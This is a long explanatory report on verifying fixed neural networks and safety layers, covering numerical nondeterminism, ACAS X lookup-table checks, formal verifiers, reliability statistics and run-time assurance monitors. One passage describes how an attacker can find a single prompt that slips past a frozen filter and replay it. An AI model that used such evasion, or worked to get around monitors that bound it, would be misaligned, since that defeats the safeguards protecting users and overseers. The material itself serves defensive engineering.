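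Parallel computing changes the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a program adds 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1, whose true sum is 2. A single core working from left to right loses the first 1 to rounding and gets 1. If two cores each add one pair and then combine the results, both lose their 1 and the total is 0. The cores are working correctly in both cases, and each method gives its own wrong answer consistently. Real networks rarely lose this much in one sum, but they compute a great many sums.

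Integer arithmetic avoids this problem as long as no sum exceeds the format's range. *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* (2021), an early presentation of the work behind ACETONE, reports no difference between the original and the generated code for one integer network. Avoiding the problem is an advantage of *quantisation*, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, often as small integers.

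But quantisation also changes the network. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1. An 8-bit format with 127 steps on each side of zero stores a weight of 0.3 as about 0.2992. A 4-bit format with seven steps on each side stores it as about 0.2857, which is almost 5% too low. The file for gpt-oss-120b, the OpenAI model described earlier, uses about 4.5 bits per parameter, so anyone who downloads it receives a quantised model.

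Average scores can hide the effects of compression. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites earlier research in which compressed models matched the originals' overall accuracy but gave different answers to a substantial share of individual questions. In a safety layer, the changed answers could include those for the few prompts it most needs to block. The developer therefore has to test the quantised build that will ship, because it is a slightly different network from the original.

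### Why the same prompt can give different text

Language models usually choose each *token* (a word or part of a word) partly at random. At a setting called temperature zero, they always choose the most likely token, but on most servers the same prompt can still produce different text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this mainly to server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch size. Other users' requests can therefore change the order of additions, and with it the last digits of the result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks and the text that follows.

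The company asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

*Batch-invariant* computation fixes the order of additions regardless of batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. But it was slower in a separate test on a smaller model, where 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

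The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server with ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens a second. When an eleventh request required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the total fell to about 415. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured losses of up to 74%. They instead process each prompt alone, then pad every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries so that the fast software always divides the sums in the same way. One step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant computation and 32.6 with CoRun. Like the fixed schedule of a heater controller, this method wastes some capacity to make the order of events predictable.

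Besides batch size, the number and version of the graphics chips can change a model's responses, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. CoRun's guarantee does not extend to different hardware, software versions or number formats. A provider could therefore change some answers by moving the model to new chips, even with every weight frozen.

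Memory left over from earlier requests can also change a model's output. To save time, servers often keep the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them. *Same Request, Different Answer* tested this on 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several turns, with requests sent one at a time. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. For one Qwen model, turning reuse on changed the output in 37.4% of task runs with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. On school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

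None of these experiments measured refusals, but a refusal is also a sequence of tokens, so a model could refuse a borderline prompt in one run and answer it in another. A device that serves one user and recalculates each prompt from the start avoids both causes of variation, so repeatable behaviour is easier to achieve there than on a shared server.

### How far the practice scales

The networks in tool chains designed for certification are tiny by the standards of current language models:

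| Network | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racing-car controller | 24,320 connections | Time bound of 83 milliseconds |
| LeNet-5, a digit recogniser | 60,000 parameters | Time bound of 752 milliseconds |
| YOLO-NAS, an object detector | About 5.7 million weights | Exact match with the reference in simulation |
| gpt-oss-120b, a language model | 116.8 billion parameters | None in the studies described here |

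Pearce and colleagues report both time bounds for fixed-point code on the same 50-megahertz processor. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues compiled the network YOLO-NAS, whose weights take up about 5.5 mebibytes. The file for gpt-oss-120b is about 11,000 times larger.

The tools had trouble even with YOLO-NAS. The compiler copied the network's biases so many times that they grew from 33 kibibytes to 297 mebibytes, and the instructions took another 93 mebibytes. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues expect that copying the biases at run time would reduce this size. They have not yet established how long the network takes to run on the accelerator, because the available timing simulator covers only part of the hardware.

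The tools also support few kinds of network. The weight estimator uses LSTM layers, which carry information from one time step to the next. Neither ACETONE nor the other open-source generators that Valot and colleagues considered could handle these layers, so the engineers rebuilt the network by hand in another tool. With a language model, the amount of computation also varies with the length of the prompt and answer. A developer could limit it by setting a maximum length for each, but would still need a compiler and a timing model for the much larger network.

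Fitting a model on a small chip is easier than meeting these standards. The model on the ten-dollar microcontroller has about five times as many parameters as YOLO-NAS, but running a model does not establish its worst-case running time or show that it matches the original. Among the parts of a safety layer that involve a network, a small separate classifier is the best candidate for compiling to these standards, if the code generator supports its operations. Refusals trained into a language model could be compiled this way only together with the rest of the model.

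## How much can be verified about a network that never changes?

Engineers can verify everything a frozen network does if it has few enough possible inputs and somebody has written down the right answer for each one. Aircraft collision avoidance comes close to meeting both conditions. Language meets neither, so language model developers have to rely mostly on tests. Freezing the model helps because test results keep accumulating for a single version.

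### Checking every entry in a table

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of a possible mid-air collision and advise a pilot or a drone how to avoid it. Its designers calculated the best advice for millions of encounters in advance and stored the results in tables. The tables would take up at least 4 gibibytes of memory on an aircraft, but a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes. Researchers have therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables, which use far less memory but get some entries wrong.

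These errors are much more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five older networks with the tables for ACAS Xu, the version for drones. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the situations that need no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those that need one. As with the compressed language models described earlier, a good average score can hide errors on the inputs that matter most.

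*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) studies a design that corrects every such error. Engineers run the trained network on each entry in the table and copy the entries it gets wrong into a smaller lookup table. In flight, the system rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest entry and searches for it in the lookup table. If the entry is there, the system gives the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network, which the engineers have already checked on that input.

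Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. The horizontal system, which advises turns, has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous pieces of advice. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading, which form a grid of 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 points. The vertical system, which advises climbs and descents, has nine networks, one for each previous piece of advice, and each covers a grid of 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 points.

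| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The network can be tested on its own training data because the table contains every input it will ever receive. Such a test is normally a mistake, since a network that has memorised the answers may do badly on anything new, but here memorising is the aim. The system agrees completely with the table across the *operational design domain* (the stated range of conditions and inputs for which a system has been designed and verified), once the engineers have divided that range into a grid. A worse network would need a larger lookup table but would not make the system less accurate.

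The experiment is better evidence for the method of checking than for the savings in memory, because the 4 GiB baseline is for a much larger system than the simplified versions tested. Against that baseline, the horizontal Safety Net is about 860 times smaller and the vertical one about 18 times smaller. But a plain array with one byte of advice for each grid point of the simplified versions would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB respectively, less than the Safety Nets use. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full specification would have about 1.2 billion states in each part of the horizontal system, and they caution that a Safety Net for it would be considerably larger.

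A network may not be necessary. Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams, which work like decision trees but store identical branches only once. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and the advice stayed the same in every entry. But the diagrams leave out the scores behind the advice, which the system needs when several aircraft approach at once.

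### What agreement with the table leaves open

The horizontal grid has 41 bearings for a full circle, spaced 9 degrees apart on average. When an aircraft is between two of them, the system uses the nearer one, so the network never receives an unchecked input. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) used the same idea to turn a check of the grid points into a complete check of a network.

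However, the advice for the rounded position may not be the best for the real one. The original ACAS X tables handle this by interpolating between neighbouring entries, which a Safety Net does not do. An earlier Safety Net gave a stronger guarantee for a smaller problem. According to Christensen and colleagues, its developers fixed several of the inputs, divided the remaining space into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification tools to check the network across each entire box. They stored the boxes that failed.

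The method also assumes that the original table is correct. Boniol and colleagues tested the ACAS Xu tables against ten safety properties that other researchers had proposed and proved for some of the networks. Four of the ten failed on at least one of the five tables, each with a specific encounter as a counterexample. A Safety Net built on such a table would reproduce these violations exactly. Engineers would first have to decide whether the table or the property was wrong, and they cannot determine that by checking more grid points.

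Finally, checking individual situations does not show what happens over a whole encounter, because each piece of advice changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed early networks together with the aircraft's motion and found them unsafe. A conversation with a language model has the same structure, since each answer affects what the user writes next.

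### Proofs about whole regions

A formal verifier tries to prove a statement about every input in a continuous region, including those between test points. One common method starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of every later number in the network. The calculated ranges can be too wide. For example, a tiny network might compute *a* = ReLU(*x*) and *b* = ReLU(*x*), then output *a* − *b*. When *x* lies between 0 and 1, so do *a* and *b*, and the method gives an output range of −1 to 1, even though the output is always 0 because *a* and *b* are equal.

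To prove that the output stays below 0.6, the verifier can split the region in half. When *x* is between 0 and 0.5, *a* and *b* are too, so their difference is at most 0.5. The same limit applies to the other half, which completes the proof. Real networks can need a great many splits, and each round may double the number of pieces to check.

Reluplex, published in 2017, was an early verifier for deep neural networks. Its developers used it on ACAS Xu networks with about 13,000 parameters each. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. Tools have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other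 1,182. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem.

The problems vary widely in size and difficulty:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | About 4,000 | Same class throughout a box in 30 dimensions |
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | Advice obeys a rule over ranges of 5 inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
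| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label if some or all of 150,528 pixel values change |

Verifiers can process a fairly large network, VGGNet16, at least for some narrow questions, such as those that allow only one pixel to change. The language model gpt-oss-120b has about 850 times as many parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are also harder to verify than simpler designs, so the team that contributed the vision transformers made them shallow and narrow.

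The sentence classifier comes closest to an AI safety layer. Its creators trained one version on questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and another on medical queries. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small network then classifies. To make each verification problem, the creators took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning and drew the smallest box containing all their lists. A verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

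Such a proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. A request phrased in a way the researchers did not generate may produce a list of numbers outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The researchers suggest that verified classifiers could screen the inputs to larger systems. That seems realistic for a small frozen filter, as long as its developer describes the proof as covering certain boxes of numbers and not a whole topic.

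Proofs can also fail because many verifiers are based on exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds. Ladner and colleagues had to specify a single version of ONNX Runtime for checking counterexamples, because small differences in the calculation can change a result very close to the boundary. A manufacturer would therefore want to prove each property with a margin larger than its chip's rounding error, which engineers can estimate with the methods described earlier.

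The verifiers contain bugs too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check.

Freezing a network makes formal verification more practical because the developer only has to prove each property once. A week-long proof is acceptable for a filter that will run unchanged for ten years, but not for one that changes every few days. Any retraining alters the weights, so the developer has to run the proof again, and it may fail.

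### Why nobody can check every prompt

A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A computer that had checked a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵. Limiting prompts to ten tokens would still leave 10⁵⁰ possible prompts.

Rounding makes the number of aircraft encounters manageable because the best advice usually stays the same across similar situations. No measure of similarity between texts is equally reliable. For example, adding the word "not" to a long prompt barely changes the text but can reverse the correct response.

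The developer also has no table of right answers to check the model against. A short rule gives the right answer for every amount when the task is enforcing a payment limit, but the right answer to a question about medication may depend on who is asking, and two careful reviewers may disagree about it. A developer can write a policy and ask people or another model to apply it, but their judgements will contain errors. Even with unlimited computing power, the developer could only list what the model does with each prompt, and would still have to decide which responses were acceptable.

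### What a test without failures shows

If nobody can check every input, a developer can still estimate how often the system fails. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, begin with a simple model in which each input has the same probability *p* of causing a failure. The probability of getting through *n* independent inputs without any failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *p*, the test must be long enough that a system with that rate would pass it no more than 5% of the time:

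```
(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p
```

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The same ratio applies to running time. Showing fewer than one failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a failure, and the tester can divide those hours among many copies of the same system.

Suppose a developer updates its product every six weeks, or 1,008 hours, and wants the evidence for each version to stand by itself. The number of units that must run throughout is the required time divided by 1,008. If the developer freezes the product for five years instead, each unit can contribute about 43,800 hours:

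| Failure rate to rule out | Hours without a failure | Units needed for six weeks | Units needed for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | About 3,000 | 69 |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | About 3 million | About 68,000 |

With 30 units and a new version every six weeks, the developer can never show a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 hours. If the same 30 units ran one version for five years without a failure, the developer could show a rate below about 1 in 440,000 hours. This is the clearest statistical advantage of a freeze. But most of that evidence arrives after release, so the first users take a risk that later users can rule out.

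The limit of one failure in a billion hours comes from civil aviation, where it is commonly applied to catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But nobody can confirm by testing before release that a system meets the limit. Butler and Finelli consider a slightly different requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

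Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no previous opinion should expect after a period without failures. In their model, the chance of surviving a further time *t* after a successful test of length *t*₀ is *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of surviving another 9,000 is only 10%. More confidence requires other grounds, such as a proof or the record of very similar products. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to believe in a typical life of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

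A language model handles separate requests, so testers can count prompts instead of hours and run them much faster than users would send them. Three million prompts might take a day on a large server. Butler and Finelli discuss this kind of accelerated testing and point out that somebody must also check whether each answer is correct. If a person needs a minute per answer, three million answers take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

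An automatic judge is faster but misses some failures. If it detects only half of them, the tester sees failures at a rate of *p*/2 and needs about 6/*p* trials instead of 3/*p*. To make this correction, the developer has to measure how often the judge misses a failure, which requires a large set of failures that people have already identified. Such a set is hard to collect when failures are rare.

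Safety standards and guidelines deal with these limits in different ways. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at SIL 4, but also recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit for software errors, because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating them. The British nuclear industry's guidelines of the time required a plant's designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, and to add separate protection if the plant needed greater reliability. By the rule above, 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000, which is a feasible test for a guardrail whose answers are easy to judge.

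### What happens to the evidence after a change

Restarting the count after a change may seem excessive, since developers usually change a program to improve it. Early repairs do help a great deal. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which the probability of failure per input was 98% after removing one bug and less than 0.08% after removing six. Freezing that program after the first repair would have left it failing on nearly every input.

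Later repairs achieve less because earlier ones have already removed the faults that cause frequent errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. Removing one of these hardly improves the program, while a mistake in the repair could introduce a fault that causes errors every day. They report that reliability eventually levels off in some large systems, and a further repair is then as likely to reduce it as to improve it.

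The main reason for resetting the count is that, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, there is no upper limit to how much a bad repair can reduce reliability. Ten years without a failure show that the old version was reliable, but the new version might contain a fault that the old one did not. To be sure that it doesn't, the developer needs either a long run of the new version or an argument that the change could not have affected anything else.

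In control code, showing that a change to one part cannot affect the others can preserve much of the existing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini write that to improve a product in small steps, its parts must interact in simple and well-understood ways, and physical separation or protected memory should stop an error in one part from spreading to another. Suppose a payment system has a fixed spending limit in ordinary code and a learned classifier that looks for fraud. If the hardware prevents the classifier from changing the memory that the spending limit uses, the developer can replace the classifier without losing the evidence that the limit works.

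This argument does not work inside a neural network, because retraining can change any of the weights and a single weight may contribute to many different answers. A developer who retrains a model to refuse one more type of request cannot identify a part of the network that stayed the same, unless they deliberately kept some weights fixed. Even then, the fixed part may receive different inputs from the rest of the network than it did before retraining.

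Comparing a new version of a filter directly with the old one is another way to keep some of the evidence from earlier tests. If testing has shown that the old version fails on at most a fraction *p* of inputs, and the two versions make different decisions on at most a fraction *d*, then the new version fails on at most *p* + *d*. A computer can count the disagreements without human judges, because it doesn't need to know which version is right. If the two versions agree on three million random inputs, that shows with 95% confidence that *d* is below 1 in a million.

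The comparison is most useful for changes that should not affect decisions, such as moving the filter to a new chip. An update that corrects the filter's mistakes is meant to cause disagreements, so people have to judge those cases, though there may be only a few thousand among millions of inputs. For small networks, a proof may eventually replace the sample. To prove that two versions agree over a region of inputs, a developer would need to describe both networks in the same problem. The verification competition's new format for specifying properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows this.

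A developer can also replay recorded inputs through the new version. This takes hours instead of six weeks and can provide as many trials as the original period of use. It works well for a filter that judges each message separately, but less well for a system whose outputs affect its later inputs. In a recorded conversation, the user's second message replies to the old model's first answer, and the new model may have answered differently. The developer must keep the recordings out of the training data, or the new version may pass only because it was trained on them.

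If engineers can check every input, however, they can quickly rebuild the evidence after changing a network. At the speeds that Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation, running both Safety Nets on all 38.6 million grid points would take about half an hour. Training all the networks took about two weeks on the same machine, so their developers could produce a new version every month and check each one completely. Freezing a network is most useful for building evidence when developers have no such check and must wait for years of use.

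### When the failure rate is not constant

The 3/*p* rule assumes that failures are as likely in use as they were in the test. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that their calculation treats *p* as constant and that the task is harder if *p* varies. A freeze keeps the program constant, but its users can still change. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product only in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. A filter that did well for five years with adult customers may fail much more often when a school begins to use it, even though its weights have not changed.

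An adversary breaks the assumption. Suppose that one ordinary prompt in a billion gets a harmful answer past a filter. A test of three million ordinary prompts has a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt, so the filter will almost certainly pass. But an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly, and the filter will then fail close to 100% of the time for the attacker, even though its failure rate for ordinary users remains one in a billion. Freezing the filter makes this worse, because the same prompt may keep working on every copy of the product.

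Developers often hire testers to attack a system before release. This finds such prompts better than random sampling does, but it does not produce a failure rate. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the 3/*p* rule would give a rate below 1 in 1,000 only if future attacks resembled a random selection of those attempts. Real attackers can study what did not work, invent new methods and share the ones that succeed.

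A proof or an exhaustive check covers every input in its range, including those an attacker chooses. If engineers have proved that a piece of code blocks every payment above a set sum, an attacker cannot find a larger amount that it lets through. The attacker would have to get around the check, for example by splitting one large payment into several small ones or by changing the code.

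## Can a small fixed layer bound a larger AI system that nobody has verified?

A small fixed layer can bound a larger, unverified system if engineers can measure how close the system is to danger and have a backup that still works when danger is near. Vehicles and aircraft often meet both conditions. An AI agent that makes payments or runs commands can partly meet them, but a system that only writes text mostly can't.

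*Run-time assurance* is a design in which a simple verified monitor switches control from a complex unverified controller to a backup before the system leaves a safe region. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup, which may be a few hundred lines of code, instead of a network with billions of weights.

### The Simplex architecture

Run-time assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple backup controller can bring it to safety, and a monitor switches between them. Engineers certify the backup and the monitor in advance, so the system stays under proper control even if the complex controller has bugs, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017).

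The monitor's switching rule depends on the *recoverable set*, the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes these from admissible states, which currently break no safety limit. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but its brakes cannot stop it in time. A monitor that waits for a limit to be broken therefore switches to the backup too late.

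The safety argument works one step at a time. The system starts in a recoverable state. Before the complex controller takes each action, the monitor calculates whether the system would still be recoverable afterwards. If it would, the action goes ahead; otherwise the backup takes over, which by definition keeps the system recoverable.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for self-driving vehicles. The proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, that the backup always has a safe action available, and that the vehicle stays within the conditions the safety layer was designed for. It assumes nothing about how the complex controller chooses its actions, so the developer can retrain that controller every night and the proof still holds. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues,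 2025) recounts that engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running. For an AI system, this suggests freezing the small layer and leaving the large model open to change.

However, the complex controller must not be able to stop the monitor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup run in every control cycle, and that a fault in the operating system can crash either one. Nesti and colleagues address this on a single embedded chip by running the neural network under Linux in one compartment and the monitor and backup in another, which also handles the sensors and motors. A hypervisor, a small program beneath both operating systems, keeps the compartments apart. If the network crashes or answers late, the monitor switches to the backup. The design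 worked on a small rover and on a motor-driven pendulum that falls over within moments if its controller fails.

### A braking example

Suppose a neural network drives a delivery vehicle, and the backup can only brake. The vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes respond after 0.1 seconds and then slow it by 5 m/s every second. During the delay it covers 20 × 0.1 = 2 metres, and braking takes another 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres, so the monitor must act when the obstacle is still 42 metres away. The required distance grows faster than the speed:

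| Speed | Delay | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1 m | 10 m | 11 m |
| 20 m/s | 2 m | 40 m | 42 m |
| 30 m/s | 3 m | 90 m | 93 m |

These totals mark the edge of the recoverable set. A real monitor has to switch slightly earlier because it checks only at intervals. If it checks 20 times a second, the vehicle moves 1 metre between checks. A check at 42.5 metres would pass, and the next one, at 41.5 metres, would come too late. The threshold should therefore be 43 metres, or about 43.6 if the network might accelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s² between checks.

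The calculation also assumes a level of friction. On a wet road covered with leaves, the same brakes might slow the vehicle at only 2.5 m/s². The vehicle then needs 2 + 80 = 82 metres to stop. A monitor that acts at 42 metres leaves 40 for braking, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. Even if the monitor's code has no bugs and runs on time, the vehicle crashes because one number in the code is wrong. Ariane 5 failed in a similar way, because nobody had checked an assumption about its trajectory.

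The manufacturer could build in the lower figure instead. On a dry road, the vehicle would then brake for obstacles up to 82 metres away when 42 would be enough, and would often stop unnecessarily. Measuring the friction while driving would avoid this but add another sensor and another estimate to verify. An update freeze makes this choice permanent, so the manufacturer has to know the worst road the vehicle will ever drive on or restrict where it may drive.

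The sensor also sets a limit. Bansal and colleagues build on an obstacle detector that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its developers proved that it will detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which rises with distance. Detection of a low obstacle may therefore be guaranteed only at close range. If it is guaranteed only within 11 metres, the vehicle should not exceed 10 m/s.

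### Exact proofs and inexact machines

At the edge of the recoverable set, even a small error can cause a collision. If the brakes in the example deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, a 2% shortfall, the vehicle hits the obstacle at almost 3 m/s.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that rounding errors can undermine a formal proof. It considers a robot that can only move towards a wall or stand still. In each control cycle, the robot may choose any speed that would not carry it into the wall before the next cycle. With exact numbers, this rule is provably safe. But once the robot touches the wall, it must choose a speed of exactly zero, and the slightest rounding error pushes it forward. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the same errors can carry the robot forward a little in every cycle until it hits the wall. Letting the robot reverse can make the rule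 safe.

Teuber and colleagues found the same weakness in a published safety proof for adaptive cruise control, the system that keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The rule in the proof allowed the car to wait until only full braking could prevent a crash, and the proof assumed that the brakes would deliver exactly that force. They revised the rule to leave room for error and proved the new version safe. They then verified a neural network of about 12,000 parameters against it, which took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for the exact-number version. In another case study, on aircraft collision avoidance, the existing rule already tolerated small errors.

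Engineers can also use a stated error margin to decide how precise the code needs to be. In the robot example, the proof held for speed errors of up to 0.25, so the program needed at most 17 bits per number instead of 32, and it ran in 30 processor cycles instead of 68. The same reasoning allows a compiled network to differ slightly from the trained one, but here the permitted difference comes from a proof about the robot's movement rather than from a set of test inputs.

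### The ASTM standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, describes this design for aircraft. It applies mainly to drones with functions that were not developed to the usual aerospace standards, such as machine-learning software or off-the-shelf parts. Developers surround the unassured function with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and an input manager that checks the data. They must build all of these to the level of rigour set by a safety assessment.

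The standard uses two boundaries. If the system crosses the outer one, run-time assurance has failed. Crossing the inner one triggers the recovery function, and the gap between them must allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. In the braking example, the outer boundary is the obstacle and the inner one lies 43 metres in front of it.

To establish where the protection applies, developers must also list the conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which a recovery function can handle it. The system may operate only in conditions that are on both lists. If the delivery vehicle's monitor works on any road but its braking calculation holds only on dry ones, the protection covers only dry roads, and only obstacles that the detector is sure to find. A manufacturer could define the operational design domain of a frozen safety layer in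 the same way.

ASTM lists cheaper updates as one benefit, because developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. But it warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. A bad controller would keep triggering the recovery function, so a vehicle might stay safe but brake too often to be useful.

### Trials on a fighter jet

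The X-62A VISTA, an F-16 the US Air Force modified to test flight control software, is one of the clearest examples of an old safety layer around new AI. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disengage the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and hand it to a human safety pilot. According to The Air Current, engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed machine-learning pilots in 2022. The Air Force Test Pilot School's chief test pilot said that every AI test flight had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

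A newer layer for the same aircraft intervenes gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it over five flights in September 2024. The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The software continually predicts what would happen if the turn began at that moment, and takes the smallest safety margin, *h*, along the predicted path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

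```
command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup
λ = e^(−βh)
```

When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the boundary, *h* is 0, so λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how sharply control shifts.

The pilot tried to break the limits, for example by flying at the edge of a forbidden area and banking towards it for about 25 seconds. The aircraft stayed out of the area and within its altitude limits, and it completed all 14 tests. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the software's model of the aircraft's actuators was too simple. The aircraft also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the system intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor.

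A pilot trying to cross the line is a demanding test of a monitor, perhaps more demanding than a well-trained network, but the supervised controller in these flights was a person, not an AI. Even if the fourteen successful tests were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above about 19%. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from the mathematics, which applies to the simplified model.

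In April 2026 the X-62A completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed jet in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. A parallel programme tested new safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no results for those rules.

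### What the protection costs

A cautious monitor can interfere constantly without improving safety. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated delivery drones whose satellite navigation gave false positions. A trained network adjusted each drone's speed, and a filter replaced any command that failed a safety formula. The filter made no measurable difference to the number of near-collisions, in which two drones came within 100 metres of each other. At its most cautious setting, and with only slight navigation errors, it overrode almost every command and still did not help. The formula covered only the next second, but the network had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, and the overrides disrupted those longer sequences.

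Zongo and Wei then fed the network the most dangerous traffic positions consistent with the navigation error, without changing its decisions. Near-collisions fell from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per simulated episode, but rose from 0.02 to 0.08 when navigation was accurate. This approach also gives up the main advantage of run-time assurance, because its safety depends on the network reacting well. The action filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the network, but here it applied to a formula that captured little of the real danger.

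A crude backup makes each intervention more disruptive. In the design that Bansal and colleagues started from, the safety layer could only bring the vehicle to a full stop. In their version, the layer first reports to the network which constraint the proposed action broke and requests another action. The new proposal must pass the same check, so the proof still holds, and the vehicle stops only if the second proposal also fails. ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

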